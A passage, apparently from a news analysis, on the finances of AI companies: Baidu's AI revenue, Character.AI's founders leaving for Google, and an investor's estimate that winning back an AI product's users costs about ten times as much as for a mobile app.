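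A company that survives may also still be unprofitable. A stock-market listing can fund its next training run when revenue from customers doesn't yet cover its costs. Large companies can wait longer for profits. Baidu earned 13.2 billion yuan from AI in the third quarter of 2026, more than half of its general business revenue, TMTPost reported in December. But its Ernie models have never been nearly as popular as its search engine once was, and Baidu hasn't won the consumer market that ChatGPT opened up. The revenue figure also doesn't show whether Baidu's AI business is profitable.

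Application companies have also run into trouble. In 2023 Li Bojie listed products that could not have existed before large models, among them the American companion service Character.AI. Investors valued the company at $1 billion that year, but its founders left for Google in August 2024.

Zhu, who invests in such companies, said in the 2025 discussion that the only number investors watch in an AI product is how many users stay. Zhu estimated that winning back a lost user may cost ten times as much as it did for a mobile app, or more. If it cost $1 for a mobile app, MiraclePlus's $300,000 would win back 300,000 mobile users but only 30,000 users of an AI product at ten times the cost. The AI startup would also have to pay for every answer those users request.
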